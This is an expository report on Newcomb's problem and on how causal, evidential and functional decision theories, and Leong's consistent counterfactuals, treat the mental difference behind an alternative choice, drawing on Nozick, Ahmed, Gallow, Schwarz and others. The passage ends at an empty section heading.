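# Newcomb-style predictors and the mental differences that counterfactuals ignore

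## Newcomb's problem and the terms it needs

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose between the acts open to it. A very reliable predictor forecasts which of two offers someone will pick and arranges the money to match, and then the person picks. The problem was devised by William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal, a friend of both men. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation, and his *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) introduced it to philosophers at large. Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's response to some 650 pages of letters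 from readers and already contained much of the later argument in outline.

### The boxes and the payoffs

A being sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only the second (one-boxing). Before the agent chooses, the being predicts the choice. If it predicts one-boxing, it puts the $1,000,000 in the second box. If it predicts two-boxing, or predicts that the agent will leave the decision to a random event such as a coin toss, it leaves the second box empty. The agent knows these rules, and the being knows that the agent knows them.

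Later writers usually call the being the Predictor, or Omega. A perfect predictor never errs. Nozick gave no figure for the being's accuracy, but asked the reader to suppose that it had often predicted the reader's own choices correctly, had never to the reader's knowledge got one wrong, and had often been right about similar people facing these same boxes. Many later versions, including the one in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024), make the first box transparent. This doesn't affect the problem, since the agent already knows what is in that box.

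How Omega makes its prediction matters more. In Gardner's column, Nozick suggested imagining the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who is checking a theory of terrestrial psychology and measures the state of people's brains before predicting, though the predictor could also be God. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) gives a more computational picture, in which Omega knows the agent's decision process and every input to it, so it can run the process itself. In both versions, Omega examines the mind that will produce the act, since the act has not happened yet.

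There are four possible results:

| | Omega foresaw one-boxing (million in the second box) | Omega foresaw two-boxing (second box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only the second | $1,000,000 | $0 |

### The two arguments

The case for two-boxing is the dominance argument. By the time the agent chooses, Omega has already either put the million in the box or left it out. In both columns of the table, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one. One act dominates another when it does better whichever way the world is, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing. The agent doesn't need an opinion about what Omega did. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the million is there. If *q* stays the same whatever the agent does, one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of *q*.

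One of Gardner's readers, the physicist Mohan Kalelkar, appealed to quantum mechanics to suggest that the box might be neither full nor empty until somebody opens it. Nozick replied with a variant in which the far side of the second box is transparent and someone has been looking into it for a week. The onlooker can see whether the money is there, and it would be odd if adding the onlooker and the transparent side changed what the agent should do.

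The case for one-boxing is the expected-value argument. The expected value of an act is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Someone who takes both boxes has almost certainly led Omega to foresee it, and will find $1,000. Someone who takes only the second will almost certainly find a million. Suppose Omega is right with probability *p*, whichever choice the agent makes. Then:

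- One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $0, which is *p* × $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000, which is $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000.

The two expected values are equal when 2,000,000 × *p* = 1,001,000, that is, at *p* = 0.5005. On this calculation, one-boxing comes out ahead even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss, and at 90% accuracy one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. With a smaller prize *r* and a larger prize *R*, the threshold is (1 + *r*/*R*)/2, which is close to one half here because *r* is so much smaller than *R*. The calculation also assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last, and as Nozick pointed out to Gardner's readers, the threshold changes if that is false.

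Both arguments use the same four payoffs, grouped differently. The table above has one column for each state of the second box. The payoffs can instead be grouped by whether Omega was right. When Omega is right, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. When Omega is wrong, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. Neither act does better in both columns, so neither dominates. Many of the letter-writers concluded that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and the contents of the second box are not.

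Nozick had considered that rule in his original essay and rejected it. His reason, as he retold it in Gardner's column, was a case about a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene for a fatal disease, and the same gene brings a tendency towards scholarly behaviour. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should therefore take up baseball to improve his chances of living. The son's choice of career cannot change who his father is, only what he should believe about it. On Nozick's view, dominance fails only where an act influences the state of the world, not where it merely changes our estimate of that state. But he cautioned that a clear case cannot settle an unclear one just by resembling it, because whatever makes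 the second case unclear might also be a reason to decide it differently.

He held that dominance applies to Newcomb's problem, but most of his correspondents disagreed. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Five recommended some form of cheating, 13 thought the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and four said such a predictor could not exist without contradiction. Philosophers lean slightly the other way. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

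Some of the letter-writers wanted to know *when* Omega makes its prediction. If it came after they had started thinking about the problem, they would try to settle on one box so that Omega could detect this. A few added that they hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick commented that they underestimated the predictor, since an Omega that reads minds well would presumably detect that hope too. If the prediction came before they had heard of the problem, they would take both boxes, because their deliberation could no longer affect it.

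### Counterfactuals, determinism and states of mind

A *counterfactual* is a supposed situation that differs from the actual one, here in the agent's choice. A one-boxer who thinks "had I taken both, I would have found only $1,000" is describing a counterfactual. Any comparison between acts involves at least one counterfactual, because the agent will perform only one of the acts.

*Determinism* is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, leaves open only one course of events afterwards. In Gardner's column, Nozick distinguishes it from predictability. Decisions might be predictable in a world without determinism, for instance if an uncaused decision could cause an earlier prediction. A deterministic world might also be unpredictable, because it could have laws whose consequences no computation yields. Newcomb's problem needs a good predictor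 but does not strictly need determinism. Still, determinism makes the counterfactuals awkward. Gallow (2022) explains in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* that, if the laws are deterministic, standard theories imply that had you chosen differently, either something would have broken a law of nature or the universe would have started out differently.

An agent's *mental state* is everything about its inner condition that bears on what it will do: its beliefs, desires, intentions and habits of reasoning, and the state of the brain or program that implements them. A *mental difference* is any difference in mental state between the actual agent and the imagined agent who chooses otherwise.

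Three theories of rational choice are divided over Newcomb's problem. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. This favours two-boxing, because the act cannot change what is already in the box. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome, conditional on having done it. This favours one-boxing, because taking one box is strong evidence that it contains a million. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the best output for its decision procedure, given everything that depends on that procedure. This also favours one-boxing, because an accurate prediction depends on the same procedure as the choice.

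Isaacs and Levinstein stress that EDT and FDT both recommend one-boxing, but for different reasons. A follower of EDT treats the act as evidence of what Omega did, while a follower of FDT thinks the decision procedure influences the prediction, though not causally. So one-boxing doesn't prove that someone is choosing an act for what it indicates.

### The ten-dollar case

Most of the difficulty in Newcomb's problem comes from the extra $1,000, which makes the dominant choice differ from the one with the higher expected value. In a simpler case without it, Omega, a predictor that never errs, examines an agent and predicts whether it will choose A or B. Omega pays the agent $10 if it predicts A and $5 if it predicts B. An agent chooses A, receives $10, and asks how much it would have received if it had chosen B.

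Most people will answer $5 without a second thought. But consider what the answer takes for granted. Omega pays on its prediction, so for B to bring $5, Omega must have foreseen B. It foresees by examining the agent, so it must have found something different when it looked. The agent who gets $5 therefore had a different brain state from the one who got $10, and had it before making any choice. (A strict follower of CDT may refuse the answer for this very reason: Omega has already settled the payment, so B would have brought $10 as well, and Omega would have been wrong.)

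The agent also can't arrive at the $5 by conditioning on what it knows. Once it is certain of choosing A, the probability of B is zero, and Hoang points out that an expectation conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. The agent has to imagine someone who chooses B, and that person's mind may differ from its own.

People who discuss such cases rarely mention this. In a comment on Leong's *The Nature of Counterfactuals* (2021), the user JBlack describes a case similar to the ten-dollar one. Amy takes box A and gets 5 units of utility, while Omega's behaviour ensures that anyone who takes box B gets 10. JBlack thinks "what would have happened if Amy chose box B" has a reasonable answer even for someone nearly certain that she couldn't have, because we can work it out from what we know about Omega. That seems right, but JBlack's answer derives the payoff from Omega's rule without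 describing what Amy would have had to be like to receive it.

There are exceptions. The forum post *Decision theory* describes agents that compare alternative states of their own "innards" and then act on the best one. Since Omega scans those innards, such agents one-box. William Bamberger, an economist whose letter Nozick quoted in Gardner's column, objected that the one-boxer's calculation compares the average payoff of people who take one box with that of people who take two. He argued that it should compare the alternatives for a single individual. His objection also applies to the ten-dollar case, because the agent was asking about himself, and "Those who choose B get $5" is a fact about other people, or about an imaginary person with another brain.

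Schwarz (2019) states the trouble most directly, in *Why would you do that?* He is sure that two-boxing is correct and is generally content with CDT. Suppose you choose B because you have every reason to. If you had chosen A, would you have had different beliefs and desires, or would a glitch in your brain have caused the choice? Schwarz writes that he hasn't seen this problem discussed, and he thinks both answers go wrong. His example is a person who stays away from a cliff edge because he is afraid of heights. If the imagined person who walks to the edge has different desires, he presumably isn't afraid. The walk then looks pleasant, and the comparison favours it even though it would terrify the actual person. If the imagined person is still afraid and walks there because of a glitch, he will turn round at once, very puzzled, and look for a doctor, which isn't the outcome anyone meant to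 evaluate either.

In the cliff case, it matters a great deal which mind we imagine behind the act. In the ten-dollar case, people attribute the missing $5 to the choice of B and don't consider the mind, although Omega would have paid $5 only if it had found a different mind. What justifies leaving out that difference?

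## Why a different choice requires a different state of mind

If an agent's state settles its choice, an agent that chooses A could not choose B with the same thoughts and the same brain. We therefore can't rule out a mental difference by imagining that only the choice changes. Something else in the imagined case has to change too. Philosophers disagree about what that change should be, and CDT has trouble with both of the usual answers.

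### The argument in symbols

Let *s* be everything about the agent that bears on its choice just before it chooses, including what it sees and remembers. Let *D* be the rule that turns such a state into a choice. The agent chooses *a*, so *D*(*s*) = *a*. Now suppose it had chosen *b*. There are three ways to fit this in:

- The state was different. The agent was in some other state *s′*, and *D*(*s′*) = *b*.
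- The rule was different. Some other rule *D′* was at work, and *D′*(*s*) = *b*.
- Neither was different. Then *D*(*s*) is both *a* and *b*, which is a contradiction.

If *D* is the agent's program, or its way of making up its mind, then a different rule is a mental difference. If *D* is just the laws of physics governing the agent's brain, then a different rule means that something broke those laws or the laws were different. So a different choice with no mental difference involves either different physics or a contradiction.

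The argument assumes that each state of mind leads to only one choice. If a truly random event determines the choice, the same state can lead to *a* or to *b*. But an Omega that predicts by examining minds couldn't always be right about such an agent.

Under deterministic laws, the change also can't begin in the agent's head. *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* (McNamara, 2024) uses the philosopher David Lewis's stricter sense of determinism, in which the laws and the state of the world at any one moment fix the past as well as the future. So if we keep the laws and change one thought at noon today, the world must also differ from ours at every earlier moment.

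Leong described the conflict in everyday terms in December 2022. People ordinarily assume that nothing settles their choice before they make it, and that the past and present state of the universe doesn't depend on what they choose. But scientifically, each brain state at the moment of decision seems compatible with only one choice. These three claims can't all be true. If several choices are possible, several brain states must be possible too, but the brain is part of the present state of the universe, which was assumed to be the same whatever the person chooses.

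Leong gives up the assumption that nothing settles the choice in advance. He thinks quantum mechanics doesn't justify it, because it only replaces determined events with determined probabilities. But if the brain state is fixed and only one choice goes with it, there is no second option to compare. So he also lets the past vary with the choice, and he prefers consistent counterfactuals, in which the agent's past fits what it does. He grants that CDT's inconsistent alternatives are often useful, because the different brain state and its history rarely matter to the decision. They do matter in Newcomb's problem, where Omega's prediction depends on them.

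### Small miracles and altered pasts

Gallow, closely following the philosopher Cian Dorr, states the puzzle more generally. Suppose that the laws are deterministic, that nothing ever breaks them, and that you choose *a*. Each of these claims about what would have happened if you hadn't chosen *a* looks true:

- There would have been no miracle, meaning no violation of the actual laws.
- The initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
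- Something that is actually true would have been false.

There is also a plausible rule for reasoning with counterfactuals: if *Q* would have been true and *R* would have been true, then so would anything that follows from *Q* and *R* together. But the initial conditions and the laws together entail every truth about the world, including that you chose *a*. So by the rule, if you hadn't chosen *a*, you would have chosen *a*. We have to drop either the rule or one of the three claims.

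In 1979, Lewis dropped the claim about miracles. On his account, the nearest world in which you choose *b* matches ours until shortly before the choice. Then there is a violation of our laws just large enough to bring about *b*, after which everything obeys them again. Arif Ahmed illustrates this in *Causal Decision Theory is false* with Nixon, who doesn't press a button on his washing machine. In the nearest world in which he does, history matches ours until perhaps a single extra neuron fires in his brain.

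So Lewis's alternative also contains a mental difference, though a small and late one. If the miracle happened in the nerves of Nixon's arm instead, he would decide to leave the button alone and then watch his finger press it. He wouldn't have chosen that movement, and decision theory compares choices. For the imagined person to *choose* the other act, something in his brain must differ before he acts. This difference is the "glitch" that Schwarz found so unsatisfactory in the case of the man at the cliff edge.

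Dorr drops the claim about initial conditions. In his alternative, nothing breaks the laws, and the large-scale course of history stays the same. The microscopic details differ all the way back, in a way that eventually produces a brain that chooses *b*.

Both answers have odd consequences. McNamara repeats Dorr's example of Frank, a philosopher who has spent his career defending a true law of nature. On Lewis's account, if somebody had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have had an exception, and Frank would have devoted his whole career to a mistake. On Dorr's account, the universe would have had to start out differently. Gallow finds both results hard to accept, since nothing we do seems to influence the laws or the initial conditions.

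On Lewis's account, the neuron misfires after Omega has examined the brain, so Omega finds the same mind and makes the same prediction, which is now wrong. On Dorr's account, the brain already differs before the examination, but a million dollars in a box presumably belongs to the large-scale history that he holds fixed. The money therefore stays where it is on both accounts, and neither gives the answer "$5" in the ten-dollar case.

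### Betting on the Past

Usually nobody cares whether a stray neuron or an altered past led to the alternative choice. Ahmed constructed a case in which somebody does care, and he calls it Betting on the Past in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition *P* and insists that she take one. *P* is roughly the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. These are the payoffs in *Causal Decision Theory is false*:

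| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. Ahmed's more precise version of *P* is true if the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she lowers her hand. Suzie is certain of determinism but still thinks she is free, a view Ahmed calls soft determinism.

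CDT recommends Bet 1. *P* depends on what the world was like ten million years ago, and nothing Suzie does now can affect that. On Lewis's account, the nearest worlds in which she takes Bet 1 and the nearest in which she takes Bet 2 both share our distant past. So if *p* is her probability for *P*, she should use the same *p* for both bets:

- Bet 1 is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*), which is 11*p* − 1.
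- Bet 2 is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is 11*p* − 10.

Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 for every value of *p*. But Suzie also knows that if she takes Bet 2, *P* is true and she wins $1, and if she takes Bet 1, *P* is false and she loses $1. A bookmaker could offer her the same choice every day and collect a dollar each time she followed CDT.

The mistake, if it is one, comes from the $10 in the table. Suzie can win it only if the past determined her to take Bet 2 and she takes Bet 1 anyway, which would break a law of nature. On Lewis's account, the violation would occur in or near her brain. Ahmed shows that taking Bet 1 amounts to staking $1, at odds of 10 to 1, on the laws being violated, when Suzie is certain they won't be.

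The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The ancient state of the world takes the place of Omega's prediction, and $9 takes the place of the extra $1,000. Ahmed thinks the case should trouble even people who are happy to take both boxes. Many thoughtful people defend two-boxing against a perfect predictor, but everyone he tried this case on, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. A believer in CDT can also dismiss this case less easily than an infallible Omega, which might be called science fiction, because plenty of sensible people are soft determinists.

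In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz suspects that the intuition in favor of Bet 2 comes largely from how the case is presented. If Billy checks whether *P* is true just by looking at Suzie's hand, the payoff depends on her act and not on the distant past. She controls her act, so CDT recommends Bet 2 as well. When the bets really do depend on the distant past, Schwarz has a weak intuition that she should take Bet 1, because the case then looks to him like Newcomb's problem. The objection seems right about the version with the hand, and it makes the verdicts from the pub less impressive, but it doesn't remove the conflict between the $9 advantage and the certain loss of $1.

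The conflict remains even if the laws are probabilistic. Ahmed describes two further bets, again on some fact about the distant past. Under these laws, the first bet has a 20% chance of winning $3 and an 80% chance of losing $1, so it loses 20 cents on average. The second has an 80% chance of winning $1 and a 20% chance of losing $3, so it gains 20 cents on average. But the first bet pays $2 more than the second whatever the past was like, so CDT recommends the first.

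Dorr's altered past helps in Betting on the Past. If Suzie had chosen the other bet, the distant past would have been different too, so her choice and *P* would still agree, and Bet 2 is the better choice. But Gallow gives a pair of cases, adapted from Ahmed's, that together pose a problem for both accounts. In one of them, you are certain that the laws are deterministic, that nothing ever breaks them, and that the initial conditions were *c*. Bet *a* pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is. Bet *b* pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is. Clearly you should take *a*.

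On Lewis's account, though, any choice you don't make would have required a miracle. If you take *a* and get $10, then *b* would have brought you $11. If you take *b* and get $1, then *a* would have brought you nothing. Either way *b* looks better, so CDT recommends it. In the other case, the same payoffs depend on whether the initial conditions were *c*, and Dorr's account leads to the same bad advice. A mental difference must have some source, and a bet's payoffs can be made to depend on whichever source a theory assigns it.

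### Ignoring outcomes that break the laws

Some defenders of CDT deny that Suzie has a decision to make. Sandgren and Williamson (2020) report in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* that Jordan Howard Sobel held that an agent in such a case can't consistently think of both acts as open. The philosopher James Joyce takes the more careful view that we face a real choice when we describe the possible states as "rain" and "no rain", but not when each state already settles what we do. Sandgren and Williamson reply that Suzie can still deliberate because she doesn't know which act she is determined to perform. They add a case in which two people face the same bets but disagree about which past is likely. Sensible advice to them would differ, and "Do what you will" would be useless to both.

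Their own proposal, Selective Causal Decision Theory, keeps counterfactuals but treats some as irrelevant to deliberation. For each act, the agent crosses out the states in which that act would break a law, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and calculates expected value as usual. For Suzie, this crosses out the $10 gain and the $10 loss, so Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1.

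Their character Simone shows how much can depend on this. She is certain that the laws are deterministic, and 99% confident of a proposition *H* about the past. If she accepts a bet, she wins a car worth $10,000 if *H* is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that *H* and the laws together determine that she will refuse. Accepting is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10, or $9,899.90, under ordinary CDT, and −$10 under selective CDT. "If I were to bet, I would win a car" is very probably true on Lewis's account, but Simone should still ignore it, because she could win only if a law were broken.

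It's less clear what she should do if she is only 99% sure that winning would break a law. Sandgren and Williamson leave this open. If she can ignore the $10,000 only when she is certain, a tiny doubt brings it back into the calculation. If high confidence is enough, someone has to choose an arbitrary threshold.

Selective CDT faces a further difficulty if the laws guarantee that Omega never errs. The two outcomes in which Omega errs would then break a law, so the agent must cross them out. That leaves $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two, so Selective CDT favours one-boxing in this case, although it was designed to preserve two-boxing. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, also doubts that Selective CDT can secure two-boxing in every version of the problem.

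Solomon's *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* argues that, more fundamentally, CDT's expected values are undefined whenever our choices *might* be predetermined. An act combined with a state that rules it out is an impossible outcome, so it has no value. But the reasoning behind two-boxing gives such pairs some positive probability. A positive probability multiplied by an undefined value is undefined, and so is any sum that contains it. To avoid this problem, we could assume that our choices aren't predetermined, give up unconditional two-boxing, or assign values to impossible outcomes and accept Ahmed's bad bets.

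In *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, Boris Kment instead proposes replacing CDT with a theory that evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts the decision doesn't affect. This seems to give the right answer in Suzie's case. Bet 1 is compatible with the actual past and laws only if *P* is false, in which case it loses $1. Bet 2 is compatible with them only if *P* is true, in which case it wins $1.

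### Keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow would rather keep CDT and drop the rule that lets us combine counterfactuals. He evaluates counterfactuals with a causal model, a set of variables and equations that describe what influences what. To work out what would have happened if you had chosen *b*, we change the variable for your choice and leave alone everything it doesn't influence. Your choice influences neither miracles nor the initial conditions, so a model with a variable for miracles implies that there would have been none, and a separate model with a variable for the initial conditions implies that they would have been the same. CDT then recommends bet *a* in both of his cases.

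But we may not combine the two results, because a model needs variables that can vary independently of each other, and the choice can't vary if the laws and the initial conditions are both fixed. So Gallow has no model that contains the choice, the laws and the initial conditions together. His alternatives leave out the mental difference because neither model has a variable for the brain, and he never has to describe a complete world in which this agent, with this past, chooses *b*.

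Schwarz raises eleven objections in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. He argues that if two partial models of the world's causal structure are both correct, we should be able to combine them into a larger one. He also objects that Gallow's theory favours accepting a bet that there are no miracles and another that the initial conditions are *c*, but gives no answer about a single bet that depends on both facts, even though that bet seems to offer much the same thing.

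In another of his objections, he supposes that the laws contain an adjustable number, and that the model holds fixed the laws' general form and the initial conditions but not the number. With a different number, history might have taken a course in which some past atrocity never happened and you bet that it hadn't. Gallow's test then implies that if you had made that bet, the atrocity would not have happened. The objection is serious because Gallow designed the theory to stop the past from depending on our choices.

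Schwarz also objects that Gallow's method requires other worlds to be as close to ours as ours is to itself. Gallow replied in the comments that there can be several slightly different ways of choosing a bet exactly as you did, each with small changes elsewhere in the world. That explains the assumption but doesn't address the missing combined model.

Sandgren and Williamson's other suggestion, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, is to accept the contradiction. They add impossible worlds to the standard account of counterfactuals, so that an agent can choose *b* while the past and the laws stay as they are.

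### Letting the question decide what stays fixed

Brian Hedden distinguishes what would happen if an agent performed an act from what the act would cause, which CDT usually treats as the same thing. If the past would have been different had Suzie chosen differently, it doesn't follow that her choice *causes* the past. So a counterfactual decision theory can count a different past in favour of an act where a causal theory can't. McNamara lists Hedden among those who would abandon CDT for a new theory. Schwarz objects to a similar position he finds in Dorr. If Suzie takes Bet 2 and *P* is true, her choice didn't make *P* true, so nothing good came of it, and Schwarz doesn't see why the choice would then be any good.

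McNamara thinks the mistake is to apply a single standard of similarity everywhere. Suppose you decline a bet on heads, and the coin, already spinning, lands heads. "If you had accepted, you would have won" sounds true, so we must be holding fixed how the coin landed, even though it landed after you declined. In his view, this is because the conversation has made the question "How did the coin land?" important. The question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each answer, and the nearest world in which you accept must be in the same group as the actual world.

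Frank and his opponent are arguing about whether the law is true, so we hold the law fixed, and the glass of water doesn't harm Frank's career. We should also hold the laws fixed when evaluating a bet on them. McNamara claims that a version of CDT based on this idea gives the right answers in Ahmed's cases and still recommends two-boxing. That would be notable because Adam Elga argues in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that a wide range of decision theories can't get both of his test cases right, one of which is a bet on the laws.

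What we imagine then depends on which question we ask. If we ask what Omega predicted, we hold the prediction fixed, and the imagined agent who chooses differently finds the same money in the box. If we ask whether Omega predicted correctly, we hold its success fixed, and the imagined agent has a mind that led Omega to predict something else. McNamara also lets facts about causation guide what we hold fixed, which presumably favours asking what Omega predicted. But the person in the ten-dollar case who answers "$5" is holding Omega's success fixed.

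## How four decision procedures construct the choice not taken

Suppose an agent faces a perfect predictor, takes one box and finds $1,000,000 in it. What would it have received if it had taken both? CDT, EDT and FDT all tell an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, which introduced FDT, argue that the theories differ only in how the agent should model the world and how it should alter the model to represent an act. They call the altered model a hypothetical and compare it to notes on scratch paper. It is a tool for evaluating an act and needn't describe a world that could exist. Leong has proposed a fourth method, which requires the hypothetical to describe a world that could exist.

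### Changing the act

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives an exact procedure for constructing the CDT alternative. It uses a causal model like Gallow's, with one equation for each variable. In our case, the agent's disposition determines both Omega's prediction and the act, the prediction determines what is in the second box, and the box and the act together determine the payment. To suppose that the agent takes both boxes, we delete the equation for the act and replace the act with "two-boxing" in the other equations. Then we recalculate the variables that the act affects and leave the rest unchanged.

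The million is therefore still in the box, and the imagined agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. This makes Omega's prediction wrong, although the problem assumes that Omega never errs. The agent has the mind of a one-boxer right up to the choice, and nothing in its thinking leads it to take both boxes, because we deleted the equation that connected the act to the mind.

In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, Carl, who follows CDT, takes both boxes in front of a perfect predictor and leaves with $1,000. Asked what would have happened if he had taken one box, he says he would have left with nothing and is glad he took both. His answer describes a world in which the perfect predictor failed to predict the choice he was asked about.

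### Conditioning on the act

To evaluate two-boxing, a follower of EDT discards the possibilities in which it takes one box and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one, without deleting any equations. Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* describes this as updating your overall picture of the world on the assumption that you have performed the act. With a perfect predictor, the second box is empty in every remaining possibility, so two-boxing brings $1,000.

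The two-boxer imagined by conditioning has no particular mind. In Sjölander's model, an "agent" is one setting of all the background factors that the model leaves unexplained. The causal calculation keeps that setting and overrides the act. Conditioning keeps the equation for the act and averages over all the settings that lead to two-boxing, and so over different agents. Bamberger objected to this move from one person to a group.

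Conditioning on an act, as EDT does, brings in every mental difference that usually accompanies the act, including ones we would rather leave out. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a choice between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike the agent's brain and reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she is almost certain to take the $1, then in nearly every case where she takes the $100, a cosmic ray has made her do it. Conditional on taking the $100, she therefore expects to lose $900 overall. So she takes the $1, and her prediction about herself comes true. It isn't obvious how a sensible agent would come to expect this of herself, but once she does, EDT counts the cost of the check-up against choosing the $100.

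### Changing the output of the procedure

FDT relies on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. If two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6288 and 1048, and one displays 7336, the other almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different. Coincidental similarities don't count as subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

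Since Omega has an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure, its prediction and the agent's act both depend on what that procedure outputs. A follower of FDT imagines two-boxing by changing the output and everything that depends on it, including the prediction. The second box is then empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but the two theories differ on the cosmic ray. The ray doesn't depend on what the agent's procedure outputs, so a follower of FDT ignores the correlation and takes the $100.

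The imagined two-boxer runs the real agent's procedure on the real agent's inputs but arrives at a different answer, so in the notation of the previous section, *D*(*s*) is both *a* and *b*. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of reasoning from logically impossible suppositions, and they call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Their formula also must be given a list of what depends on what. In their defense, they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. The comparison is fair for an agent that is still deliberating and doesn't know its own output, but it helps less once the agent knows that it took one box and asks about the other choice.

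### Replacing the agent

Leong objects to this contradiction in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*. Let *f* be the agent's decision procedure and *x* its input. Under FDT, the agent considers what the world would be like if *f*(*x*) were *b*, when *f*(*x*) is really *a*. Leong thinks this question doesn't strictly make sense. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so we could "prove" that two-boxing pays any sum. One remedy is to restrict which deductions we may draw. Leong prefers to look for a different function *f′*, similar to *f*, for which *f′*(*x*) really is *b*, and substitute it for *f* in every process that subjunctively depends on *f*.

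In Newcomb's problem, the imagined agent is then a real two-boxer, with a past that made it one. Omega examines the agent's mind, correctly predicts two-boxing and leaves the second box empty. The agent gets $1,000, and nothing in the story is impossible. Leong calls this a raw counterfactual, and it is what this report has so far called a "consistent counterfactual". He uses "decision counterfactual" for the CDT version, which changes only the act.

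The actual agent took one box and received $1,000,000. Its two-boxing alternative looks like this:

| | What changes | What stays fixed | The imagined agent's mind | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The act and its effects | The agent's past, the prediction and the box | A one-boxer's | $1,001,000 |
| EDT | All the agent's probabilities, in the light of the act | Only what the agent is certain of | An average over everyone who might two-box | $1,000 |
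| FDT | The procedure's output, wherever something computes or predicts it | The procedure, its input and whatever doesn't depend on the output | The real agent's, with an output it cannot give | $1,000 |
| Leong | The procedure, and as much of the past as that requires | The laws of nature and Omega's rule | A real two-boxer's | $1,000 |

*Contingent Free Choice* (2019) expresses the disagreement in terms of closest worlds. One-boxers think Omega is still right in the closest world where the agent chooses differently, while two-boxers think Omega is wrong in that world.

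### When changing only the act is good enough

Leong argues that act-only changes work well, despite being inconsistent, because they approximate consistent counterfactuals. Someone who drove to work might wonder whether the train would have been quicker. In a consistent counterfactual, the commuter who takes the train has a slightly different brain and a history that produced it, and nobody has the data to work that history out. But the train would have arrived at 8:40 in any case, so we can change the act, leave the past alone and still get the right answer.

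The approximation fails when the altered past affects the result, as in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's earlier mind determines the prediction. Changing only the act leaves the prediction fixed as part of the agent's surroundings. Leong thinks we should return to consistent counterfactuals in such cases.

A causal decision theorist will deny that changing only the act is an approximation of anything. On this view, an agent should care about what its act causes, and the history that would have led to a different act is irrelevant. The commuter example can't show which method is the standard and which is the approximation, because both give the same answer about the train, as they do in other everyday cases.

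Death in Damascus, a case that Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from an old story, gives more reason to distrust act-only changes, even for people who don't favour one-boxing. Death perfectly predicts which city a man will be in tomorrow and will meet him there. Fleeing to Aleppo costs the man the equivalent of $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. Because he follows CDT, he compares the two cities by imagining a change in his own location but not in Death's. At least one city therefore always seems to offer an even chance of survival or better. Somebody then offers him, for $1, a random coin that even Death can't predict, which would give him a real 50% chance. He declines because he already calculates his chances as at least that good, yet he knows that without the coin he will certainly die. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that more elaborate versions of CDT, due to Frank Arntzenius and James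 Joyce, also turn down the coin.

### What "similar" leaves open

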